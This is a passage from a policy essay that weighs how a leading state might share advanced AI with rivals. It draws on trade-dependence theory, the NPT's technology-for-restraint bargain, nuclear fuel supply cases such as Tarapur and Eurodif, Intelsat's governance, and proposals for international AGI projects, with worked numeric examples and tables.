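Benson and colleagues think such wars are rare because governments can see the danger coming and limit or end the trade. Copeland mostly treats a decision to restrict trade as a cause of fear, but in Benson and colleagues' model a restriction can keep the peace by stopping dependence from growing. Both could be right at different times. Ending trade early does a buyer little harm, but by 1941 Japan already relied heavily on American oil.

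### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose trade is worth 100 to a country if it continues, a cut-off would cost it 60, and war is worth 20 after allowing for its costs and the chance of defeat. If the country's leaders put the chance of continued trade at p, they expect peace to be worth

100p − 60(1 − p) = 160p − 60.

Peace and war are equally attractive when p is 0.5. Below that, leaders who care only about the expected value will prefer war.

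Suppose the country comes to rely more on the trade, so that a cut-off would mean a loss of 140. Peace is then worth 240p − 140, and the threshold rises to about 0.67. Leaders who put the chance of continued trade at 0.6 would have preferred peace before but would now prefer war, even though the supplier is just as reliable.

| Situation | Trade continues | Trade is cut off | War | War is attractive if p is below |
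|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | −60 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Deeper dependence | 100 | −140 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Larger benefit, same harm from a cut-off | 200 | −60 | 20 | 0.31 |
| Deeper dependence, and war also ends the supply | 100 | −140 | −60 | 0.33 |

The larger benefit in the third row makes peace more attractive because losing the supply would do no extra harm. AI sharing might work this way if the recipient kept its own laboratories running and only supplemented them with the leader's models. It would be closer to the second row if the recipient closed its laboratories and moved its public services onto hosted models.

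The fourth row comes close to the liberal argument. The first three rows assume that dependence doesn't change the value of war, which is reasonable if the country hopes to capture a replacement supply, as Japan did in the Dutch East Indies. In the fourth, war would also end the supply, so deeper dependence makes war worse by the same 80 points and the threshold falls. Benson and colleagues similarly find that a high risk of losing trade leads to war only if enough of the trade would survive the fighting.

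### From oil to AI

A lagging state could not capture a hosted model as Japan captured oil wells, because the supplier could switch it off first. If the state expected to lose access, it would have more reason to build a substitute than to start a war. The case of chips is less clear because so many are made in Taiwan. Benson and colleagues note that some analysts think China's reliance on Taiwanese chips protects the island, while others think China might invade to end that reliance. The first view is more convincing if an invasion would wreck the factories or cut them off from foreign equipment.

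Copeland's advice on China follows from his theory. According to Responsible Statecraft, he thinks that all-out economic containment combined with interference in China's domestic policies could push Beijing towards a military conflict over Taiwan or the South China Sea, and he warns against it. He wants the United States to keep strong forces in East Asia while assuring China that trade will continue as long as it avoids aggression. That assurance is hard to give while American chip controls keep changing, because Chinese leaders can take each new restriction as a sign of what will come next.

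ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, which introduces an interview with Barnhart, describes several parallels with 1941. Japan wanted self-reliance, Washington thought this threatened the international order, and American agencies fought over how to apply export controls and financial sanctions. But a chip embargo would hurt China more slowly than the loss of oil hurt Japan, because Japan burned some of its stock every day, while chips already installed in China would keep working. China also has an AI industry that can develop substitutes, and both countries have nuclear weapons, which make war much less attractive.

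A bigger difficulty for the theory is that AI could itself change the military balance. Copeland argues that a supplier may accept trade that strengthens the buyer because it gains leverage and cooperation in return, and he cites American trade with China from 1985 to 2010. Maass doubts that a rational supplier would accept this, since the buyer could become strong enough to ignore the leverage. Copeland replies that the buyer's growth might slow for other reasons. That is less reassuring if the supplier is sharing AI that could quickly improve the buyer's weapons or help it build better AI.

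The chance of continued supply may then depend on how useful the benefit is. In the starting case, leaders who put that chance at 0.6 expect peace to be worth 36. Suppose the supplier offers better models, raising the value of continued access from 100 to 150 while the loss from a cut-off stays at 60. If the leaders think their growing strength will worry the supplier, they may lower their estimate of the chance to 0.35. Peace is then worth only 13.5 to them, so the better offer has made war more attractive.

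Benson and colleagues cannot settle this question, because military power stays fixed in their model. Monteiro and Debs let a weaker state's economic growth add to its military strength, which gives the stronger state a reason to hold back growth that would make the two countries richer in total. They find that peace with full economic growth is possible only if holding back growth would have little effect on the military balance. A promise to keep supplying a medical model is therefore easier to believe than a promise to keep supplying the chips for training frontier models.

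Even a completely reliable supply would not remove the lagging state's incentive to start a preventive war. The worked example compares peace and war at a single moment, but the leading state's own AI would keep improving. If the lagging state thinks war is worth 20 now but will be worth −100 in three years, it may attack now, even though it expects to keep its access until then.

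## Nuclear power: peaceful technology in exchange for giving up weapons

Nuclear power stations and nuclear bombs can use the same material. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and about 90 per cent for a bomb. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Reactors also produce plutonium, which a country can extract from the spent fuel and use in weapons. Governments that wanted to spread nuclear power without spreading the bomb had to decide which parts of the technology to share and what to ask for in return.

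### From Atoms for Peace to Article IV

In his *Atoms for Peace* speech to the UN General Assembly, US President Dwight Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to a new international agency, which would guard it and distribute it for farming, medicine and electricity. He admitted that the American monopoly had ended and that the knowledge several countries now had would eventually reach others, "possibly all others". Because secrecy was already failing, the United States had less to lose by sharing than it would have had in 1945. Eisenhower did not ask the recipients to promise anything about weapons.

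The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but the bargain of peaceful technology for giving up weapons came only with the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) of 1968. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes how it entered the treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to countries that lacked it. Many of those countries objected to a treaty that let five states keep their weapons and gave everyone else nothing. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of the objectors could build a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers particularly wanted them to join.

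In the final text of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them (Article II) and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material (Article III). In return, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits every member to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. But it doesn't specify a supplier, price or quantity, so a country that keeps its promises cannot demand a particular reactor or fuel shipment from anyone. A member can also withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

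The historian Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, denies that the treaty was a trade. He argues that the United States did not commit to helping members, and that it kept sharing technology with some countries outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the offer was essential to persuading the countries that would have to give up nuclear weapons. Both could be right, since a vague promise may be enough to persuade countries to sign.

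Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. It is hard to tell how much civilian technology contributed to this gap, because some of the countries without weapons also had a nuclear-armed ally. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons, though Matthew Fuhrmann also finds that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Rebecca Gibbons finds that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some countries to join non-proliferation agreements once most suppliers required them to. Anna Getmansky finds that countries receive more IAEA assistance when they make concessions on non-proliferation, but also when they hold influential positions in the agency.

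### A model of the bargain

Stafford and Trager ask whether a similar trade could prevent a race for transformative AI, by which they mean a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation between states. In their two-player model, the leader starts G discoveries ahead of a lagging state. Nobody knows how many more discoveries transformative AI will take.

In each period, both states choose whether to do research, which costs 1. They then learn whether either has made a discovery, caused an accident or reached transformative AI. Finally, the state that is ahead can share any amount of its extra knowledge with the other. The game ends when one state reaches transformative AI, but the AI affects both states' incomes forever.

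| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ν | Chance that a state doing research makes a discovery in a period | 0.4 |
| θ | Chance that the next advance at the frontier brings transformative AI | 0.1 |
| α | Total income per period from one unit of knowledge | 0.9 |
| φλ | Chance of an accident times its cost to each state, per researching state | 0.25 |
| τ | Winner's gain in every period after transformative AI | 1 |
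| κ | Loser's loss in every period after transformative AI | 4 |
| δ | Weight of next period's income relative to this period's | 0.95 |

The two states split the income from knowledge they both have, α/2 each, while the leader keeps the full α from knowledge only it has. Accidents are the externality, a cost one state's choice imposes on another. Each state expects to lose 0.25 per period to accidents if only the leader does research, and 0.5 if both do. Knowledge the leader passes on carries no accident risk, because the leader has already tested it.

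Under the pact, the lagging state stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap stays at G. The leader keeps the last discovery, the one that produces transformative AI. If the lagging state does any research, or the leader fails to share, both stop cooperating for good. The pact enforces itself only if both of these conditions hold:

- The lagging state values the pact at least as much as a race starting from gap G.
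- The leader, having just made a discovery, values the pact at least as much as keeping everything and racing from gap G + 1.

A wider gap makes racing less attractive to the lagging state but more attractive to the leader. When α is below a certain threshold, a wide enough gap always prevents a race, either because the two states make a pact or because the lagging state gives up by itself. Above that threshold, Stafford and Trager find cases in which the pact works only if

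G′ ≤ G ≤ G″,

where G′ is the smallest gap at which the lagging state will cooperate and G″ is the largest at which the leader will. Outside this range both states race until one of them wins. They show that such a range exists if discoveries come often enough, each is unlikely enough to bring transformative AI, the stakes τ + κ are high enough, and α is in a middle range. If α is too high, no gap works.

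### A worked case

With the values in the table, the leader makes an ordinary discovery with probability 0.36 in each period of the pact. The lagging state then receives an older one, worth 0.45 per period from then on. With probability 0.04 the leader reaches transformative AI, and the lagging state loses 4 per period from then on. An income of 1 per period, starting next period and lasting forever, is worth 19 today. For the lagging state, one period of the pact is therefore worth

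−0.25 + (0.36 × 0.45 × 19) − (0.04 × 4 × 19) ≈ −0.21.

The pact survives each period with probability 0.96, so its total value is −0.21 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.96), or about −2.4. The value is negative because the lagging state expects to lose in the end, but it will still accept the pact if racing would be worse.

The other figures below come from solving the model for a race, and they leave out income that a state would receive either way. The last column gives the outcomes Stafford and Trager report.

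| Gap | Lagging state's chance of winning a race | Lagging state: pact or race | Leader: share or break the pact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 or 1.7 | 37.2 or 33.9 | Lagging state races |
| 2 | 24% | −2.4 or −4.7 | 37.2 or 36.3 | Pact holds |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 or −8.2 | 37.2 or 37.7 | Leader stops sharing |

Here G′ and G″ are both 2, though other values give a wider range. If κ falls from 4 to 1, the lagging state would accept the pact and the leader would break it, whatever the gap, because the leader would no longer fear losing a race enough to keep the pact. Higher stakes can therefore make a deal possible.

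The pact can also hold when monitoring is poor. In one extension of the model, the lagging state can do research in secret. It sometimes gains by cheating, but not if transformative AI is far off or accidents are very likely or damaging. In another extension, the lagging state cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one unit of knowledge on a fixed schedule. This also works for some parameter values, although the deal may collapse if the leader has bad luck in its research and runs out of knowledge to share.

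Paying the lagging state to stop research can fail where sharing knowledge succeeds. Under a cash deal, the technological gap between the two states keeps growing until the leader can stop paying without fear of a race. The lagging state expects this and refuses the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the lagging state close enough to threaten to race again. Stafford and Trager mention API access as something else the leader could offer. It would probably have the same weakness as cash, because the gap would keep growing.

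### Where the model fits AI badly

The NPT is meant to separate reactors from bombs, and inspectors can at least measure uranium. In the model, each discovery builds on the one before in a single line, so everything the leader shares also brings the lagging state closer to transformative AI. This does no harm in the model as long as the gap stays the same, but it would matter to a leader who fears what the lagging state could do with the knowledge itself. The model assumes that tested knowledge is safe to share, which is much more plausible for accidents than for deliberate misuse. For example, a method for training better medical models might also help someone design a pathogen, however far ahead the leader remained.

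The model also assumes that the lagging state can stop research for years and then resume it with the same chance of success. In practice, its laboratories would lose staff and fall behind on equipment, so the state's threat to restart would weaken and the pact would begin to resemble the cash deal.

The model also assumes that both sides know the initial gap between them. In the worked case, misjudging the gap by a single discovery turns a stable pact into a race, and the gap in AI is hard to judge because companies keep much of their research secret. The model also leaves out attacks and sabotage, which Stafford and Trager defer to later work. A lagging state that found the pact's terms unbearable could only race, so the model is of little use for studying the incentive to attack or sabotage a rival preventively.

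### Tarapur: when the supplier changed the terms

A supplier cannot take back knowledge it has shared, but a reactor needs fresh fuel regularly, and the supplier can stop sending it. Sarkar (2018) quotes a claim that the US State Department wanted to lead in supplying reactors because this would give it the chance "to exercise the maximum control".

In 1963 the United States agreed to help India build the Tarapur power station near Bombay and supply its fuel for 30 years. India could not make the enriched uranium itself, as Prime Minister Morarji Desai told the Parliament of India (1978). In 1974 India, which had not signed the NPT, exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. Washington responded by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate restrictions on nuclear exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*.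 A 1978 US law then banned nuclear exports to any country other than the five recognised nuclear powers unless it opened all its nuclear facilities to inspection. India would allow inspections at Tarapur but not at all its facilities.

According to ThePrint's *When President Jimmy Carter lobbied US Congress to allow sales of uranium*, President Carter overruled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in April 1978 to send India more than eight tonnes of fuel. In 1980 he approved almost 40 tonnes more. The commission and the House of Representatives opposed the 1980 shipment. Carter telephoned senators to save it, and the Senate voted 48 to 46 against blocking it. India's fuel supply thus depended on several American institutions, and even a president who wanted to keep the promise to provide it nearly failed to do so.

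Carter had a practical reason to keep supplying India with fuel. If the United States stopped, India could claim that Washington had broken the agreement and that India was now free to extract plutonium from its spent fuel. That stock of spent fuel gave India some leverage over its supplier. Washington's leverage would expire with the contract in 1993, and India claimed that it could then use the plutonium for any purpose, including weapons. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, written nine years before the contract ended, urged the United States to threaten to cut off supplies while it still had fuel to withhold.

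The United States eventually stopped its deliveries, and in 1982 President Reagan agreed that France could supply Tarapur instead. France announced in 1993 that it would stop too, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993), and some Indian officials thought this was a ploy to make India sign the NPT. India did not sign, and it tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. In 2005 President Bush promised to seek full civil nuclear cooperation with India and to ask Congress to adjust American law. Controlling the fuel for one power station gave Washington some influence over that station, but far too little to change India's weapons policy.

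### Eurodif and Urenco: two ways to share an enrichment plant

Part-ownership of a supplier might seem safer than a contract. Belgium, France, Iran, Italy and Spain set up Eurodif in 1973 to enrich uranium at a plant in France. According to *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* in Arms Control Today, the other partners helped pay for the plant and could buy its fuel, but only France ran it and had the technology. This suited non-proliferation well because the other partners had no access to the technology and so could not copy it.

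In 1974 the Shah of Iran lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion towards the plant, which would have entitled Iran to buy 10 per cent of the output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. After the revolution of 1979 the new government, which at first had no interest in nuclear power, cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. A long legal dispute followed. France repaid the loan with interest, $1.6 billion in total, under a settlement at the end of 1991. By then Iran wanted nuclear power again and asked for the uranium, but France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990.

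Iran never received fuel from Eurodif. It kept an indirect share of about 10 per cent, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) confirmed that this gave it neither access to the technology nor a right to enriched uranium. By then France was also withholding Iran's dividends under UN sanctions. Iranian officials cite the affair as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable. This is only partly fair, because Iran cancelled the contract first. But the refusal of 1991 showed that a shareholder without its own plant could be left with only money, which sanctions could then block.

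Urenco, the other multinational enrichment company, gives its partners a more equal position. Germany, the Netherlands and Britain operate it under an international agreement, whereas French law alone governed Eurodif. Urenco also has plants in all three countries, so no single host can shut out the others as easily. This makes dependence less worrying, but the partners must trust one another with technology that could make bombs. The technology can also leak, as it did in the 1970s, when the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor working for Urenco and used them in Pakistan's enrichment programme.

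### The fuel bank and the case for depending on others

The IAEA owns a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which it calls a supplier of last resort. The bank opened in October 2019 and holds 90 tonnes, enough to fill a typical large reactor once or refuel it three times, according to the IAEA. Russia and the United States keep their own reserves.

A country can buy fuel from the fuel bank only if an exceptional disruption has cut off its supply and it has no other source. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material, and the IAEA's board must not be considering any problem with its compliance. These rules stop the bank from helping a suspected weapons programme, but they also exclude the countries most likely to face a political cut-off. India would not have qualified in 1980, because it refused inspections of all its facilities. A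 country in Iran's position, with a long-running dispute over inspections, could not count on the bank either.

The bank doesn't require its customers to give up enrichment, and the IAEA says the bank doesn't affect their right to develop their own fuel facilities. Article IV doesn't mention enrichment, so governments can disagree about whether the right to peaceful nuclear energy includes it.

Iran insists that it has a right to enrich uranium. Before the United States and Israel attacked in February 2026, American negotiators offered to pay for Iran's nuclear fuel if it stopped enriching for ten years. Iran International's *US envoy says Iran began nuclear talks insisting on 'inalienable right'* reports that Iran rejected the offer and claimed a right to enrich all its own fuel. The envoy, Steve Witkoff, also said Iran had called the offer of free fuel an assault on its dignity, according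 to Fox News' *Trump's special envoy to the Middle East explains how Iran negotiations fell apart*. The White House described stricter terms, under which Iran would permanently dismantle its enrichment plants in return for fuel, an end to sanctions and a joint civil nuclear programme. These are all American accounts of the talks.

Witkoff concluded that Iran wanted enrichment for weapons, and some evidence supports this. Before American and Israeli strikes in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, far above the level power reactors need. But Iran also had an ordinary reason to refuse, because accepting would have meant relying for years on fuel from a country that had recently bombed it. The second round of attacks did not change its position. In November 2026, RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*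 (2026) quoted Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the national security council, as saying Iran would not remove "a single atom" of the material.

Most countries with nuclear power have accepted dependence with much less trouble. Eurodif, which came to supply almost 100 reactors around the world, was one of four large enrichment companies, so a customer that lost one supplier could try another. Fuel is also easy to store, and a reactor can run for a year or more between deliveries. *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, from The Astana Times, reports that nobody had ever asked to use the reserve. This suggests that serious interruptions are uncommon, but it doesn't prove that the guarantee reassured anyone, because the agency designed the reserve for rare use.

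For a country on good terms with several suppliers, building an enrichment plant to avoid such a small risk would probably waste money. Stafford and Trager add that countries under a major power's nuclear protection can give up technology at a risk the major powers themselves would not accept. The fuel market's good record therefore comes largely from countries that their suppliers had little reason to punish. India lost its American fuel after quarrelling with Washington over its nuclear programme, and an AI leader's rival would have to expect similar quarrels.

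## Intelsat and proposals for jointly owned AI

A country that doubts a supplier's promises may prefer to own part of the supplier, as the partners in the enrichment companies Eurodif and Urenco did. A much larger group of countries jointly owned Intelsat, the consortium that from 1965 carried telephone calls and television between continents by satellite. The United States could have built the system alone, but it invited other countries to share ownership. It held a majority of the votes at first and later gave it up. Some researchers think governments could develop advanced AI in a similar way.

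### A consortium under American control

When the US government committed to a global satellite system in May 1961, the Soviet Union had just put the first man in space, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, explains that the US government wanted a quick success in the space race and more influence in developing countries. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build its own network, mainly for the rich countries that made most of the calls.

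A 1962 law provided for the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, which began work in February 1963, according to the company's own history, *COMSAT at 15* (1978). Comsat was a private company, but the US president appointed three of its 15 directors. It became Intelsat's American member, its largest owner and its manager.

Governments signed interim agreements in August 1964. Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), each member's quota set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The United States had 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Comsat's share of the planned $200 million budget was $122 million. The negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. Forethought notes that they also counted long-distance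 domestic calls, which raised the American share because it included calls to places like Hawaii and Guam.

Comsat could win any ordinary vote by itself. For 14 kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, it needed another 12.5 percentage points of the vote. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 between them, so Comsat also needed some European support. But if the members had not agreed after 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5, so the Europeans could delay a satellite that the other four wanted but not block it permanently. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

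Later members could hold no more than 17 per cent in total, and every founder's quota would shrink in proportion to make room for them. The American quota of 61 per cent could therefore fall no lower than about 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83).

As manager, Comsat chose the contractors and signed the contracts, but it needed the members' approval for those above $500,000. It had to seek the best equipment at the best price. If bids were about equally good, it tried to spread the work among members roughly in proportion to their quotas. This approach still favoured American firms.

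### What members gained and what Washington kept

Intelsat's members received satellite service, a return on their investment and the right to own the ground stations that linked their telephone networks to the satellites. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the system reached every inhabited continent. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology, so joining was the quickest way to get a service and some influence over it.

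Members also gained some technical knowledge. They could use inventions made under Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own system, and the agreements excluded anything to do with rockets. Western countries relied on the United States for launches, so a member that wanted its own satellite had to ask Washington to launch it. To protect Intelsat from competition, Washington agreed to launch Symphonie, a communications satellite built by France and West Germany, only if they did not use it commercially. The French took this as an argument for a European rocket, which would end Europe's reliance on American launches, and the first Ariane flew in December 1979.

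Comsat knew how much satellite capacity each member used because the charges depended on it. A member that left Intelsat would keep its ground station, but the station would be of little use until the member found another satellite.

### How the American share of power fell

The interim agreements obliged the United States to call a conference on permanent arrangements, which it did in February 1969. American negotiators had expected to lose influence there. They had cared most about early decisions, especially the choice of satellite, and had wanted to make them while their technical lead was large. The Europeans had expected that lead to shrink, so they had accepted poor terms in 1964 in return for a chance to renegotiate. After a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia, the conference agreed on a text in May 1971, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973.

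Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) and the accompanying operating agreement, each member's ownership share was based on its share of the traffic. A member whose traffic share rose from 2 to 3 per cent had to buy another 1 per cent of Intelsat, and members whose shares had fallen got money back.

| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, 1973 |
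|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Quotas, with 61% for the United States | Share of use, recalculated each March, with a minimum of 0.05% |
| American votes | Equal to its quota, and always a majority | At most 40% on the board of governors |
| Important decisions | The largest member plus 12.5 points | Two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or all but three of the governors |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat under contract until 1979, then Intelsat's own staff |
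| Equally good bids | Work shared out roughly by quota | Choice that best encourages worldwide competition |
| Separate international systems | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |

The cap applied only to votes, so Comsat could still own more than 40 per cent. According to the United Nations' 1981 edition of the agreement, the board divided any votes above the cap equally among the other governors. With 40 per cent of the votes, the United States could stop the others from reaching two-thirds. But a measure also passed if all except three governors supported it, regardless of how many votes those three had. The United States therefore needed three other governors on its side to be sure of blocking a measure.

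An assembly in which every country had one vote could expel a member that broke its obligations, but only by a two-thirds majority. The United States could no longer decide by itself who stayed in. The assembly also gave its opinion on any separate international system that a member wanted to build, including whether that system would do Intelsat serious economic harm. These opinions were only recommendations, and the rules did not apply to satellites built solely for national security.

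The United States thus kept a promise to give up control, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a leading AI state to make a similar one. But the country lost fairly little by keeping it, since it still had its rockets, its own military satellites and the largest vote, and Intelsat's headquarters stayed in Washington.

### The Soviet Union, China and the end of the consortium

The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat, which was open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. Forethought suggests that the Soviet Union had little reason to join, since most of its long-distance traffic was domestic. It would also have been a minor shareholder in a company-run American project, because the 1964 rules limited all later members together to 17 per cent. The United States had kept the first negotiations out of the UN partly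 because it feared Soviet delays. In 1971 the Soviet Union set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, which stayed small.

The People's Republic of China joined Intelsat on 16 August 1977, after the United States had lost its majority. Taiwan, a member as the Republic of China, had withdrawn in December 1976. In May 1978 communist Vietnam announced that it would keep its membership. Neither Beijing nor Hanoi had much reason to trust Washington, but Intelsat offered them international telephone lines without requiring them to give up anything of military value.

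Intelsat had to charge every customer the same rate for the same type of service, a rule that succeeded at first but later became a problem. When competition from regional satellites in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor countries too, where it had few competitors and could have charged much more. Rich members lost interest in paying for this arrangement. The end of the Cold War also gave the United States less reason to use satellites to win over developing countries, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

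### Four designs for shared AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a tentative plan, "Intelsat for AGI", on this history. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and would ban other frontier training in their countries. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

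The United States would own 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that followed the rules, and the project would sell the last 23 per cent in stages. The United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. All the founders together would have 67 per cent of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed.

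The United States might have a two-thirds majority by itself, depending on how the project counted unsold and non-voting shares. Until the project sold the last 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 per cent already allocated, or slightly more than two-thirds, and any shares that companies bought would carry no votes. The second condition, the other founders' consent, would then be the only limit on the United States.

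The founders would also have physical ways to stop an American takeover. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically possible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. This is stronger protection than Intelsat's members had. But a data centre normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so the host country might be able to copy the weights then.

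China could buy shares and votes, but it would have no switch and no part of the weights. If it stayed outside and stopped frontier training, it would still receive hosted access, some of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it refused, the members would shut it out of trade in AI. This is a better offer than the one in Amodei's 2026 essays, though the founders could still withdraw it.

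*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it. It would resemble bodies like Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries, and the IAEA's fuel bank. To get access, countries might have to accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. A strong, neutral Collaborative might also make a race less dangerous, because a country that fell behind could still use good AI.

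Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing one highly secure laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would be in a neutral country such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. Its researchers would begin with specialised scientific systems and share discoveries such as new medical treatments with all members, but not normally the underlying research. The paper sets aside the question of whether governments would agree to this.

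*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) offers the simplest plan for sharing AI with a rival. The two governments would merge a leading American AI company with a leading Chinese one, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, and put their AI investment into the merged laboratory. It would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. Because a model costs almost nothing to copy, both countries could have it at once. They would also split the computing power for running it roughly equally, since the same model is worth much less to a country that can run only a few copies.

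| Design | Who holds the weights and chips | Who votes | Where the hardware sits | Check against a better secret model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, 2026 | The project, with encrypted weights split among founders | Countries, by equity | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | A compute limit on outside training, with oversight |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Presumably the Collaborative or its partner companies | Not specified | Not specified | Left to a separate monitoring body |
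| MAGIC | The single laboratory | Not specified | A neutral country | A ban on large training runs, which members verify |
| Joint US–China laboratory | Both countries would have the model and similar power to run it | Not specified | Not specified | The laboratory is meant to stay ahead of every other |

### Checking for a better model elsewhere

A country could join any of these projects and keep its best AI work at home. That could defeat the purpose of the joint project if a secret model gave the country a decisive advantage. Intelsat barely had this problem, because a secret communications satellite would not have made a member's Intelsat calls less useful. The Intelsat treaty also explicitly allowed separate military satellites.

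Hausenloy and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations outside MAGIC and make cloud companies enforce the ban. Forethought's limit is a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷, and developers would need the project's permission to exceed it. Limits like these are easiest to enforce on private companies that rent computing power. A government could order its own data centre to hide a training run, so the members of MAGIC would also have to track chips and verify one another's compliance. Better training methods let developers build the same model with less computing power, so Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time, which would bring more ordinary projects under inspection.

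Ho and colleagues warn that states may refuse to sign strict agreements because they fear that others will cheat undetected and that inspections could reveal secrets to an adversary. The researchers think large training runs may be easier to detect because they need so much computing power. Automated monitoring might also let inspectors examine a run without learning everything about it.

Goldstein and Salib recognise that either the United States or China might develop a better model in secret and share an inferior one. They propose giving the joint laboratory the best researchers and the most computing power, so that no secret project could match it. To cheat, a government would have to hold back people and chips that the laboratory expected to receive. But unless each country knew how many chips the other had, neither could be confident that the joint laboratory was the best.

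### Sharing a service or sharing military power

Unlike Intelsat, which gave its members telephone lines, a joint AI project might give its members a source of military power. In the 1960s, the United States kept its most dangerous technology, rockets that could launch nuclear warheads as well as satellites, out of the Intelsat agreements. AI developers may find it much harder to separate useful capabilities from dangerous ones, because both could come from the same model weights.

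Forethought accepts that this makes an AI version of Intelsat harder. It suggests limiting membership to the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, or giving a few founders full access and everyone else less. Either option would reduce the danger of sharing but leave China with little reason to feel safer. Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war.

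Forethought also hopes that AI could monitor how members used a shared model and prevent military use. This is plausible for a hosted model, but not once a member has its own copy of the weights. Sharing would be easier if AI helped defenders more than attackers, or if developers built good defences first, but nobody can promise either.

Ho and colleagues would require members to accept the rules, and might exclude states likely to use AI aggressively. Some members would probably want to exclude a rival that already has nuclear weapons and large AI companies. China is promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization, so exclusion might strengthen a competing group.

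Goldstein and Salib instead want both countries to have the military power that AI provides, because neither could then use it to dominate the other. On this view, keeping dangerous abilities out of the shared model would be a mistake, since each country would go on developing them separately. The argument works best if having equal AI leaves the two countries about as secure as they are now. If AI made surprise attacks much easier, two equally armed countries could both be less safe. The United States would also have to share far more than it did through Intelsat, where it gave up its majority but kept the rockets.

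## Satellite navigation: why GPS users built their own systems

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a group of American military satellites that lets a receiver find its position anywhere on Earth. Anyone with a receiver can use the civilian signal, and the United States asks for nothing in return. Unlike Intelsat's members, GPS users don't pay for shares or vote on how the system runs. Yet China, the European Union and India have all built navigation satellites of their own. Indian and Chinese accounts say their countries did so because the United States refused them GPS during military crises, but the evidence for both stories is thin.

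### What the United States can do to GPS

Each GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the time on its atomic clock. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light, c, to get a distance. The receiver's own clock is cheap and runs wrong by some unknown amount b, which shifts every distance equally:

measured distance = true distance + c × b.

That leaves four unknowns, the three coordinates and b, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. Light travels 100 metres in a third of a microsecond, so a timing error that small puts the measured distance off by 100 metres.

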